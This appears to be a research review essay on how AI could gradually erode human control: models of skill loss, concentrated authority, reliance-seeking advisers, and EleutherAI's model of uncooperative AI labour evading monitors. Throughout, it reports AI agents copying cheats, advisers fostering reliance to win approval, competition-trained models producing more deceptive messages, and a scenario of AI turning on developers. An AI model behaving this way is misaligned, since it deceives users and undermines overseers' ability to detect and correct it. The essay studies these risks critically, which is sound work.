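Institutions can use AI and other software for correction too. Automated screening already helps investigators find suspicious articles, and Barnett and colleagues suggest that software could flag laboratories for human auditors, which would make audits cheaper. The phone-app experiment in Kenya and Kouremetis's tests of strict instructions for AI agents showed that people can also anticipate or discourage gaming. In Vaid's 2026 experiments, agents were much less likely to copy a teammate's cheat if they had seen it rejected. Visible correction can therefore protect other agents, which corresponds to a lower *w* in the small model.

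AI could outpace correction by increasing the number of papers faster than the number of audits. Kusumegi and colleagues found in 2025 that scientists who adopt AI tools post more papers. Suppose a funder can afford enough audits to cover 1.94% of papers. If output rises by 44%, which is within the range of increases in that study, the same number of audits covers only 1.35%. In Barnett and colleagues' simulation, that drop reduces the chance of avoiding collapse from 95% to 71%, even though no laboratory has become less honest.

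So far, there is better evidence that AI increases output than that it overwhelms correction. Bekkerman and colleagues found in 2026 that most long-term trends in scientific writing had continued. Most of Richardson and colleagues' data end in early 2024, and their growth rates do not separate articles written with AI from the rest, so the rapid growth of paper mills cannot simply be blamed on language models.

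Even if AI helped both sides equally, delay could still cause trouble. Suppose it doubled *a*, *w* and *k* in the small model. Four institutions would settle at the same gap as before, twice as fast, but the longest delay they could tolerate would fall from 2.3 years to about 1.2. An inspectorate that acted on two-year-old information would have kept the gap under control before AI, but would now make it swing more and more widely. It would need to collect and act on information faster as well as correct more. Software can speed up the analysis of a survey, but it may do little to shorten a court case or bring forward an election.

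## When does drift become irreversible loss of control?

In Manheim's formula for collective failure, the goal recovers at once if the agent that pushed the total past the threshold withdraws. The lock-in in Braganza's model would also reverse if someone improved the proxy. Like these two, most models of Goodhart drift show how an outcome becomes bad but leave open whether people could still reverse it.

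A bad outcome becomes an irreversible loss of control only if people can no longer correct it. They might lack the skill or authority to undo the damage, or the independent judgement to notice that anything is wrong. Several models of how this could happen were published in 2026.

### A countdown with no way back

In Sahoo's model, institutional capacity shrinks each year through delegation and disuse. The model gives dates for when capacity falls below a threshold, after which, Sahoo argues, recovery is no longer feasible.

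| Scenario | Annual loss from full delegation | Annual loss from disuse | Years until the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 3% | 2% | 40–50 |
| Baseline | 8% | 9% | 15–20 |
| Aggressive | 15% | 15% | 8–12 |

Sahoo takes the agreement among the scenarios as evidence that the threshold does not depend on particular parameters. But the equation has no term for rebuilding, so different loss rates can change only the date on which the threshold is crossed.

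The date also depends on the threshold, which Sahoo does not specify. Losses from full delegation alone would reduce capacity to 25% in about 46, 17 and 9 years, which fits all three ranges. For the baseline scenario, the same calculation gives 8 years with a threshold of 50% and 28 years with 10%. The equation does not change when capacity crosses the threshold, and the irreversibility comes from a verbal argument that institutions would rather spend money on AI and emergencies than on rebuilding human expertise.

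The loss rates have weak support. Sahoo's sources for the 8% include a 1989 book that supposedly tracked the privatization of the UK Prison Service, though Britain's first privately run prison didn't open until 1992. For the 9%, Sahoo combines estimates of institutional forgetting with a claim, sourced to a paper called "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory", that complex cognitive skills decline by 10–20% a month without practice.

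Sahoo also converts monthly rates into annual ones inconsistently. People who rely on AI supposedly become 10–15% less accurate at correcting it each month, which Sahoo treats as an annual loss of 10–15%, although elsewhere Sahoo equates a loss of 10–20% a month with 60–95% a year, which is roughly right. At 10% a month, capacity would fall to 25% in 13 months instead of 17 years.

According to Sahoo, a full set of reforms, including protected budgets and compulsory human deliberation, would let capacity recover. The paper gives no equation that could produce this result.

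As historical evidence, Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention, adjusted for inflation, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never returned to its level before the financial crisis. Sahoo describes this as a fall from about 86% to 52% of total federal spending, which cannot be right, since the total in 2007 was about $2.7 trillion. Even accurate figures would not show that the government was unable to restore the spending, because it may have chosen not to.

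### Adding a way to rebuild

Sahoo's verbal argument can be written into the equation. Suppose an institution needs experienced officials to train new ones, and also needs enough influence to defend the training budget. Both depend on its existing capacity, so capacity appears twice in the rebuilding term:

*C*_(t+1) = *C*_t − 0.08*C*_t + ρ*C*_t²(1 − *C*_t)

The 8% loss is Sahoo's baseline figure for full delegation and excludes the loss from disuse. The value of ρ, the strength of rebuilding, is only illustrative.

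| Rebuilding | Long-run capacity |
|---|---|
| ρ = 0.3 | Zero, from any starting level |
| ρ = 0.5 | 80% if capacity starts above 20%; zero if it starts below |
| ρ = 0.5, and outsiders restore 0.5% of the missing capacity each year | About 80%, from any starting level |

With ρ at 0.5, an annual loss of 8% and no outside help, the threshold is 20% of full capacity. An institution at 25% recovers, while one at 15% declines to nothing. Delaying a response can also make a reversible decline permanent. If the annual loss rose above 12.5%, the stable state near 80% would disappear and capacity would start to fall. Cutting the loss back to 8% would then save the institution only if capacity were still above 20%.

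A little outside help removes the threshold, but recovery can still be slow. An institution that had lost all its capacity would need about 140 years to regain half of it, or about 32 years if it also stopped delegating. A decline that is reversible in the model can therefore last longer than the lifetime of anyone alive when it happens.

### Delegation that follows performance

In these calculations, the amount of delegation is fixed. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, let it respond to results. A learner has skill θ and delegates a share *p* of the work to an AI with skill θ_a. Both quantities change over time:

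rate of change of θ = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − *p*)(1 − θ) − Δ*p*θ]

rate of change of *p* = κ*p*(1 − *p*)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θ_a)²]

The learner gains skill by working alone and loses it by delegating, at a rate set by Δ. Delegation rises whenever the AI does better work than the learner, at a rate set by κ.

If *p* is fixed, skill always settles at (1 − *p*)/(1 − *p* + Δ*p*), so there is no threshold. If *p* responds to performance, the learner ends up either with full skill and no delegation or with no skill and complete delegation. Suppose the AI and the learner both have a skill of 0.5, and Δ is 2. A learner who starts by delegating less than a third of the work eventually regains full skill, and one who starts by delegating more than a third loses it all.

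Better AI makes the bad outcome more likely. If the AI's skill is 0.8, even a learner with a skill of 0.8 has to start below about 11% to avoid it. The danger is also hard to see, because a learner who is worse than the AI gets better results at first by delegating. The two outcomes persisted when Huang and Vishnoi tried other formulas for learning and forgetting, added a second skill, and let learners learn something from the AI's work.

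The low-skill outcome is still reversible. Learners who keep choosing whatever works best today stay trapped in it, but if a teacher takes the AI away, skill grows back from any level above zero. With Δ at 2, a learner who delegates everything takes about 51 units of time to fall from a skill of 0.5 to 0.01, but only about 6 to climb back without AI. Huang and Vishnoi chose the equations partly for mathematical convenience, so this ratio can't be used to predict how quickly real people relearn.

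In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) are much more pessimistic about recovery. In their simulations, human capability falls from 59% to 16% of its maximum as AI capability rises from 0.85 to 0.90, where 1 is the level of human experts. They warn that after a decade of delegating to AI, a society would need centuries of practice without it to recover.

Their equations support this only with an unusual combination of rates, in which people forget quickly and relearn slowly. Relearning starts slowly but speeds up, because people with some capability learn faster. Getting from zero to half of full capability takes about 4.6/α, where α is the learning rate. Park and colleagues estimate α at 0.013 from international school test scores. If that is an annual rate, recovery would take about 350 years. But at their matching rate of forgetting, 0.004, a decade of complete delegation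 would remove only about 4% of capability.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that current evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not the threshold. GPT-4 reached the threshold in March 2023 by their measure, which compares AI and human scores on professional benchmarks. So researchers could already look for a sudden drop in unaided skill and check whether the skill returns when people stop using AI.

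People who lose a skill can often learn it again from others, but not if the whole community has stopped learning. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models people who need both general knowledge and information about their own situation. An investor, for example, has to understand bonds in general and also know when she will need the money. Studying teaches her both, and some of what she learns adds to the community's shared knowledge. An AI that tells her exactly what to buy gives her less reason to study, and she doesn't consider that studying less also leaves others with less shared knowledge.

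If people's effort responds strongly enough to these incentives, shared knowledge can settle at a high level or collapse to zero. According to the Stone Center's summary of this research, *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), learning sustains the stock of knowledge as long as the stock stays above a critical threshold. Outside help that raised the stock back above the threshold would therefore allow learning to sustain it again. But once AI advice is accurate enough, knowledge can no longer settle at the high level, and outside help would only delay the collapse unless someone also made the advice less accurate. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider AI that produces general knowledge of its own. In that case, shared knowledge can still collapse, but it stays above zero.

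### Who still has the authority to decide?

People could keep all their skills and still lack the authority to use them. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) describe authority in terms of decisive coalitions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a choice whenever they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. On a five-person planning committee that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions.

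Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways in which AI can reduce human agency, and the committee can illustrate each:

- Human disenfranchisement: the city automates most of the work and leaves the remaining decisions to one official instead of five.
- AI enfranchisement: AI systems take over three of the five votes. They can now settle any choice on their own, while the two remaining people cannot settle anything without an AI's agreement.
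- Agenda control: all five people keep their votes, but software picks which two of twenty proposals they see.

Agenda control is the hardest to detect, because a count of who votes would show no change.

To track such shifts, Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They also identify a terminal state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices and authority cannot become any more concentrated. Whether AI is in charge in this state depends on who belongs to that coalition. A human dictator would also fit the description, as would a jury that has to reach a unanimous verdict, because its only decisive coalition is the whole jury.

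The mathematics proves that such an end state exists, but whether a society would move towards it, and whether it could come back, are empirical questions. Similarly, Arrow's impossibility theorem, a classic result about voting, proves that any rule for ranking three or more options that meets certain conditions lets one voter decide everything, but not that real committees will turn into dictatorships.

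In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to reverse the end state. The AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. All three are plausible, but they depend on how AI systems behave and what fallback capacity institutions have kept, and the structure of coalitions does not determine either.

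Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how widely an AI's authority extends. But if the share of cases in which doctors overrule a diagnostic system falls from 10% to 1%, they may have stopped checking, or the system may have improved. A hospital could find out by occasionally inserting a wrong diagnosis and seeing whether anyone catches it. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, which would provide much more direct evidence about reversibility.

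### Advice that makes people more reliant

An AI with no vote and no power to act might seem safe, since people can always ignore it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, shows how this can stop being true as people get used to following its advice. Let ε be the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. It changes each round according to

ε_(t+1) = (1 − δ)ε_t + η(1 − ε_t)

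Here η measures how strongly the latest message encourages reliance, and δ is the rate at which reliance fades. The adviser's reward is the person's approval, and people who already rely on the adviser approve more readily. A flattering or habit-forming message may therefore reduce approval now but increase it later.

In Oberman's main example, reliance never fades. Each habit-forming message lowers approval by 0.1 units and closes 1% of the remaining distance to complete reliance. Full reliance would add 1 unit of approval per round, and the adviser values each round 5% less than the one before. If the system erases its influence every 15 rounds, the best strategy is always to give the most helpful answer, but if it does so every 16 rounds, encouraging reliance becomes worthwhile.

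The change at 16 rounds is initially tiny, because the adviser benefits from sending only one habit-forming message, which raises ε to 1%. Without resets, the adviser sends such messages for 64 rounds, until its advice determines about 47% of what the person does. The person in this example values a difficult task that the adviser steers them away from, so they can then guarantee themselves only 53% of what they could achieve alone.

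A safety check before release would miss this, because it would measure the person's reliance before the adviser had increased it. A permanent cap on ε limits how much control the person can lose from then on. Frequent resets remove the incentive to encourage reliance. Neither safeguard reverses earlier losses. Someone who sells their house on bad advice may later learn to ignore the adviser without recovering the house.

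The results depend on the assumptions that the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done anyway, that approval rises with reliance, and that the person either obeys the advice or follows a plan made without it. The last assumption rules out learning from the advice, which is one of the most useful responses to it. For example, a driver told to take a detour might infer that there is a traffic jam and choose a better route. Oberman also leaves out changes in what people want and the loss of skills through disuse, both of which could make the problem worse.

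How fast reliance fades matters a great deal. If it faded by 5% a round in the main example, encouraging it would never be worthwhile, even without resets, and any existing influence would halve in about 14 rounds. The model therefore gives a good reason to limit long-term reliance on AI advice, but does not show that such reliance is permanent.

### Would people let it happen?

Oberman notes that the people who enforce a cap on AI influence also use AI. If they come to rely on its advice too, the cap may not hold. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence step by step, a process they call gradual disempowerment. Critics think such accounts underestimate how strongly people would resist.

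Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios include feedback that speeds up the decline but none that slows it. People react to new technology, sometimes violently. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to take different paths, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely. In the capacity equation, a country that kept its human expertise could provide the outside help that removes the threshold elsewhere.

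This is a fair criticism of models like Sahoo's, which leave out recovery. But Jedlička does not estimate how strong the resistance would be, and he acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. His own list of social mechanisms also includes lock-in, with the example of Britain's standard railway gauge, which Parliament settled in 1846.

Resistance may also weaken when people need it most. A strike works because the employer needs the workers. If AI can do their jobs, they lose that leverage, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI-enhanced security forces could contain a revolt. If resistance depends on people's economic importance, there would still be a threshold past which they couldn't regain control, as there is when rebuilding depends on existing capacity. Voting rights, property and independent courts could provide longer-lasting leverage, but only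 if governments continue to respect them.

Another objection is that most people might lose influence without everyone losing it. If AI systems reliably do what their owners want, the income that used to go to workers will go to the owners of capital, who are human, and governments can tax it. Political leaders and the heads of AI companies could ask their AI systems whether they were about to lose control, and they are few enough that they might agree to stop. The convincing versions of the scenario would then either require misaligned AI, which pursues something other than what people want, or end with power concentrated in a small group. People might also be better off letting well-aligned AI make many decisions, because it could decide more competently and less selfishly.

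For anyone outside the small group, though, the loss of control would be just as real. *Human empowerment in an AI society* counts people imposing their will on others as a form of disempowerment, and argues that such people succeed because of how society's systems are designed. The two risks can also reinforce each other, because a government that no longer needs its citizens' work or taxes is easier for a small group to capture.

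The objection about misalignment partly depends on what "misalignment" means. Oberman's adviser encourages reliance because it maximizes approval, which is an imperfect proxy for helping people. It does not seek power or disobey anyone. If this counts as misalignment, gradual disempowerment does require misaligned AI, but of a kind that companies could easily create by rewarding whatever users like. Customers might even prefer an AI that flatters them to one that warns them. Leaders who wanted to stop might also fail to reach an agreement if none of them could verify what the others' AI systems were doing.

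Critics can reply that a gradual decline would leave researchers years in which they could use increasingly capable AI to study the problem and correct mild misalignment. This is a serious reason to doubt that the decline would continue to the end, but it depends on people noticing the problem while they still have the skills and authority to act. Zvi is less hopeful in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He argues that the problem would remain even in worlds that had survived the other threats from AI, and says he knows of no good solution.

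## What do simulations predict when their parameters are uncertain?

Few modellers of collective Goodhart drift have measured how fast the damage grows or how fast people repair it. Sahoo borrowed loss rates from other settings, and Braganza varied one parameter at a time without knowing the values in any real institution. Simulations like these can show how a mechanism works, but the predicted size and timing of the effect depend on the parameter values the modeller chooses. Data don't always determine those values, since very different parameters can fit the same data.

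### Three institutions with the same gap

In the small model of correction, the gap between proxy and goal in a single institution grows by *a* units a year, and staff close it at a rate *k*, so it settles at *a*/*k*. Suppose researchers measure a steady gap of 2 units. Each row of the table fits that measurement exactly. Now suppose AI makes the proxy easier to optimize, which adds 1 to *a*.

| Drift, *a* | Correction rate, *k* | Gap today | Gap after AI adds 1 to *a* | Time to get halfway there |
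|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 2 | 22 | 14 years |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 1.4 years |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 months |

A disturbance might tell the researchers which row they are in, but measuring today's gap more precisely would not. If the staff went on strike, for example, the gap would start to grow by *a* units a year, and the researchers could measure *a* directly.

Economists call this the identification problem. *A Critical Guide to Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models in Economics* (Fagiolo, Moneta and Windrum, 2007) notes that simulations with many adjustable parts can generate a wide range of outputs, which makes it easier for rival models to fit the same facts. *Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models* (Windrum, Fagiolo and Moneta, 2007) reports a reviewer's suggestion that a model is good enough for a policy question if every version that the data allow gives the same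 answer. The gap widens in all three rows but exceeds 3 in only some of them.

### How economists validate simulations

An agent-based model simulates many individuals or firms that follow their own rules and affect one another, like the laboratories in Smaldino and McElreath's model. *Validation of Agent-Based Models in Economics and Finance* (Fagiolo, Guerini and colleagues, 2017) describes how economists usually build one. They pick some established facts to explain, such as the distribution of firm sizes, and write rules for the agents. They then run the simulation many times with different random numbers and compare the output with the facts. They test a policy, such as a change to a tax rate or a regulation, only after making this comparison.

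A common scale grades how well such a model matches reality:

- Level 0: it is a caricature.
- Level 1: it reproduces large-scale patterns qualitatively.
- Level 2: it matches those patterns quantitatively.
- Level 3: it also matches the behaviour of individual agents quantitatively.

Publication in economics normally requires level 1. It is debatable whether Smaldino and McElreath's simulation reaches that level, because the simulated research methods deteriorate to their limit, whereas the researchers' own survey of statistical power found no trend over five decades.

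To estimate parameters, economists often search for the values that bring the simulation's statistics closest to the real ones. The answer depends on which statistics they compare. Fagiolo and colleagues report a test with nine simple time-series models, in which each model's output was used in turn as the real data. Comparing averages identified the right model 44% of the time, comparing variances 22%, and comparing patterns of rises and falls 88%.

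Bayesian methods start from a range of plausible parameter values and update it with data. If the data hardly distinguish between those values, the result may mostly reflect the modeller's starting range, even though it looks like an estimate from the data.

In a more demanding test, one large model of the economy reproduced between 65% and 80% of the causal relationships that researchers had estimated from US data for 1959 to 2014. Nobody has fifty years of data on an economy run largely by AI, so forecasts of gradual disempowerment can't yet be tested this way. Even a model that passes may be wrong. Fagiolo and colleagues conclude that validation can show that a description of the world is bad but never that it is correct.

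### Two pools of AI labour

EleutherAI's 2026 model of AI governability attempts to quantify loss of control. It uses equations for whole populations instead of simulating individual agents, but it has the same problem with uncertain parameters. The model divides the AI labour used to build the next generation of AI into two pools. Cooperative labour produces successors that people can oversee and correct, while uncooperative labour produces successors that resist oversight. The model classifies labour by task, so a system that misbehaves in 5% of its tasks contributes to both pools.

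Four processes determine how large each pool becomes:

- Leakage: cooperative developers, human or AI, produce some uncooperative behaviour by accident, perhaps by training a system on a test that it can pass by cheating. The central estimate is about 6% of their output.
- Self-propagation: uncooperative behaviour passes itself on, for instance through training data that an older system wrote. The central assumption is that it does so as effectively as cooperative behaviour.
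- Detection: monitors start out catching half of all misbehaviour. Catching it gets harder as AI systems become more complex and as uncooperative labour finds ways to evade the monitors.
- Repair: developers fix known problems at a constant rate. At the start they have fixed about 28% of all misbehaviour, including the kinds they have not yet detected.

With the central estimates, the uncooperative share starts at 5% and settles at about 25%. EleutherAI treats any share above 10% as high risk but calls that threshold somewhat arbitrary. The equations also become less reliable above 10%, because they leave out what a large uncooperative pool might do, such as attack the cooperative one.

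The model measures time by the growth of AI labour instead of in years. On the central path, the share crosses 10% when AI labour is about ten times human labour, or 3.3 doublings after the two are equal. If AI labour doubles every five months, those 3.3 doublings take about 17 months. EleutherAI's range for the doubling time is three to seven months, so the crossing could take from 10 to 23 months even if every other number is right.

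### A simplified version

A stripped-down version makes the result easier to follow. Suppose AI does all the work, both pools propagate equally well, and developers always repair a share *O* of uncooperative behaviour by making it cooperative. Let *q* be the uncooperative share and *k* the leakage rate. In each generation, leakage adds *k*(1 − *q*), the existing pool reproduces itself, and repair removes a share *O* of both. The uncooperative share is steady when

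*q* = (1 − *O*) · [*k*(1 − *q*) + *q*]

which gives

*q* = (1 − *O*)*k* / (*O* + *k* − *Ok*)

The values in this table are illustrative.

| Repaired share, *O* | Uncooperative share if *k* = 0.05 | Uncooperative share if *k* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 9% |

Without repair, even the slightest leakage eventually makes all labour uncooperative, because EleutherAI assumes that accidents never make an uncooperative system cooperative.

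With EleutherAI's starting values, *O* at 0.28 and *k* at 0.062, this formula gives 14%. Evasion explains most of the difference from 25%. In the long-run solution of the full equations, the repaired share *O* falls to about 19% because uncooperative labour has made misbehaviour harder to detect. The formula then gives 21%. The rest of the difference comes from repairs that discard work instead of making it cooperative.

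### Bringing the share below 10%

EleutherAI also calculated how much each process would have to change, with the others held at their central values, to bring the uncooperative share just below 10%.

| Change | Amount needed |
|---|---|
| Less leakage from AI developers | About half the central estimate |
| Weaker self-propagation of uncooperative behaviour | About 30% weaker than for cooperative behaviour |
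| More effective monitoring | About 3 times |
| Faster repair of known problems | About 6 times |

Repair has sharply diminishing returns. Even extremely fast repair leaves the uncooperative share of labour at about 8%, because developers can fix only what they have found. The model converges to the same long-run share even if it starts with less uncooperative labour. Slightly more pessimistic parameter values lead to complete takeover.

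EleutherAI concludes that AI developers underinvest in safety and suggests roughly tripling the investment. This conclusion follows from its central estimate, which assumes that all misbehaviour is self-propagating. Little of today's misbehaviour is, but EleutherAI expects this to change as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. If only a tenth of misbehaviour were self-propagating, the long-run share would be about 1.5%. Changing this assumption can therefore move the forecast from well above the risk line to far below it, without any change in the data.

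### One observed rate, several possible worlds

Observed misbehaviour is the only quantity in the model based directly on evidence. EleutherAI sets it at 2.5%, based on Google DeepMind's simulated tests for sabotage and OpenAI's monitoring of its models for deception. If monitors catch half of all misbehaviour, the true rate is 5%. But studies of monitoring have found catch rates from about 30% to 90%, which would put the true rate between 8.3% and 2.8%. EleutherAI calculates the leakage rate by assuming that leakage and repair are currently in balance, so errors in the other estimates carry over into this one.

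A much worse world could produce the same observations. In one of EleutherAI's examples, leakage is 0.47 and nearly 40% of AI labour is already uncooperative, but monitors catch only 7% of it. EleutherAI considers such poor monitoring implausible, but the observed rate alone could not rule it out.

To represent this uncertainty, EleutherAI drew seven parameters at random from plausible ranges and ran the model many times. The uncooperative share ended below 10% in 35% of runs. This figure depends heavily on the ranges, so it is not the probability of a good outcome. More than a third of the draws set leakage from AI developers below 0.03, which would be enough to give the central path a good outcome. A 30% disadvantage in self-propagation for uncooperative labour would also be enough, but no draw included one, because the range ran from 15% weaker to 35% stronger than for cooperative labour.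 A range centred on equal strength would have produced more good outcomes.

Watching the observed rate would help somewhat. If the rate when AI labour equals human labour is no higher than today's, the proportion of good outcomes rises from 35% to 60%. If it is higher, the proportion falls to 29%. A high rate therefore predicts a bad outcome more reliably than a low rate predicts a good one. But every good path in the sample had a bad counterpart whose observed rate stayed within two percentage points of the good path's rate indefinitely.

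### Constant rates and a fixed policy

EleutherAI lists many limitations of the model, the most important being that it holds leakage, self-propagation and the rate of repair constant. In *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, a new system turns against its developers. When EleutherAI represented this as a jump in leakage to 0.9, keeping the uncooperative share just over 10% required about 30 times as much monitoring and repair. When leakage and self-propagation varied strongly over time, with occasional extreme values, the proportion of good outcomes fell from 35% to 20%.

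Developers in the model also devote a fixed share of their effort to safety, however much misbehaviour they find, so the 25% is a forecast of what happens if nobody reacts. Real developers and governments might react strongly, as New York did when newspapers exposed its exam marking, though that took a decade. The model assumes that repairs never damage cooperative work by mistake, which makes more monitoring look safer, and its drawbacks smaller, than they would be in practice.

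EleutherAI found support for one of its predictions, that newer audits would find more misbehaviour in the same AI system. In its published reports on its models, Anthropic rescored several older systems with newer versions of an auditing tool called Petri, and the misbehaviour scores tended to rise. This is good evidence that audits can miss misbehaviour that later ones catch. However, the AI judges that did the scoring also changed, so stricter marking could explain some of the rise. Almost any model in which monitoring improves would make the same prediction, so this success provides little evidence about leakage, self-propagation or the 25%.

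A riskier prediction is that observed misbehaviour will start to accelerate as AI takes over more of AI development, unless developers do more to stop it. Checking this prediction would test the self-propagation assumption more directly, especially if researchers also traced misbehaviour from one system to the next.

### What competition did to two language models

El and Zou's simulated markets give a rough measure of how much harm accompanies success on a proxy. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 1,024 products, a model wrote sales pitches, and 20 simulated customers with different biographies chose between them. The model then trained on the pitches that most customers preferred. In a second version, it also learned to predict the customers' comments. El and Zou repeated this with political candidates and news stories, and tested the models on 1,024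 new items of each kind. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for false claims and other harms.

The study's headline sales gain of 6.3% means that the trained model won 56.3% of its contests against the untrained one, not that it sold 6.3% more. The headline pairs of figures for sales and elections combine results from different models or training methods. The table instead pairs results from the same model and training method, using the training that included customers' comments.

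| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Some of the changes are small. Llama's 14% increase in deceptive marketing amounts to about 27 misleading pitches out of 1,024 instead of 23. Qwen's increase on social media is much larger, from about 17 posts to 49, but Llama became more accurate on the same task and won more contests.

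The results also depended on how the audience was simulated. When El and Zou described the simulated people only by characteristics such as age, education and income, misrepresentation in sales still rose by an average of 18%, but disinformation in elections did not rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell by about 6%.

Real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated result. This suggests the gain in persuasiveness was real. But the participants did not have to buy anything, so they could not discover a false claim and stop trusting the seller.

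The experiment could inform the drift rate *a* in the small model, or the leakage rate in EleutherAI's. But it does not justify a single constant, because the change in false messages ranged from a fall of 2.3 percentage points to a rise of 3.1. It also covered only one round of training, and did not test whether the false claims would accumulate over further rounds or pass to a successor, as uncooperative behaviour does in EleutherAI's model.

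### Disempowerment in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for signs that AI assistants were weakening people's control over their own lives. They used AI classifiers to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from about a week in December 2025. They counted a conversation as potentially disempowering if it could give the user false beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement with the AI's, or hand the AI decisions that depended on the user's values. Some users, for instance, had Claude write every message they sent to a romantic interest.

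Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might badly distort the user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software development.

Sharma and colleagues also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. In another 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they later regretted. Both figures are probably underestimates, since people who regret taking an AI's advice may never go back and say so.

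A rate per conversation does not determine how many people are affected. If severe distortion occurred at random, someone who had 1,000 conversations a year would have about a 53% chance of at least one severe case in that year. If a few vulnerable users accounted for most of the cases, almost everyone else would have none. Sharma and colleagues could not distinguish these possibilities because they analysed each conversation separately to protect privacy.

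In a sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, especially from about June 2025. It rose even within the riskiest topics, so a shift in what people talked about cannot fully explain the trend. But the people giving ratings may have changed. For example, as AI models made fewer basic mistakes, users would have had fewer to complain about, and personal conversations would have made up more of the sample. Signs of actual harm also declined again towards the end of the period. The trend is a reason to keep measuring, but it is not a reliable estimate of the rate of drift.

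The ratings are more useful for testing whether approval is a good proxy for helping people. Users gave a thumbs-up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to conversations in general. Their ratings were also above average when they had adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted against their values. Ratings seem to reflect harm only when users notice the harm.

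Training on approval could therefore make the problem worse, but one test found little sign of this. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used a preference model (another name for the reward model in RLHF) to pick the best. Picking from more answers hardly changed how often the chosen answer was disempowering. However, that preference model had also been trained to favor honesty and harmlessness, so training on raw approval might give a worse result.

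These findings could help set two inputs to Oberman's model of AI advice, namely how much people rely on the advice at the start and whether they approve more of an adviser that has more influence over them. The findings cannot show how fast reliance grows and fades. They also do not measure the loss of skills in Sahoo's model, because Sharma and colleagues do not count losing a skill as disempowering in itself. For example, a sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS can still go where they want.

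### Measuring the rates that matter most

Researchers could estimate how reliance changes by following the same volunteers for several months, including periods without the assistant. Reliance would be much less worrying if people soon went back to making their own decisions during those periods than if they remained unable to.

EleutherAI proposes estimating how often AI systems misbehave by saving old models and records of their work, then testing the models again with newer audits. Suppose successive audits of one saved model found misbehaviour in 2.5%, 4%, 4.8% and 5% of its tasks. The levelling off would suggest a true rate of about 5%, so the first audit would have caught only half of the misbehaviour. The drawback is that developers would be using newer models by the time they knew this.

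Self-propagation is harder to measure because it depends on the most effective strategy that uncooperative AI finds in real conditions. Gray Swan's cheating rates measure how often current models misbehave, but not whether that misbehavior spreads to other models. Vaid's experiments come closer to measuring this, since agents copied cheats they had seen a reviewer accept. But those cheats spread between teammates, and EleutherAI's forecast depends on transmission from one generation of AI to the next.
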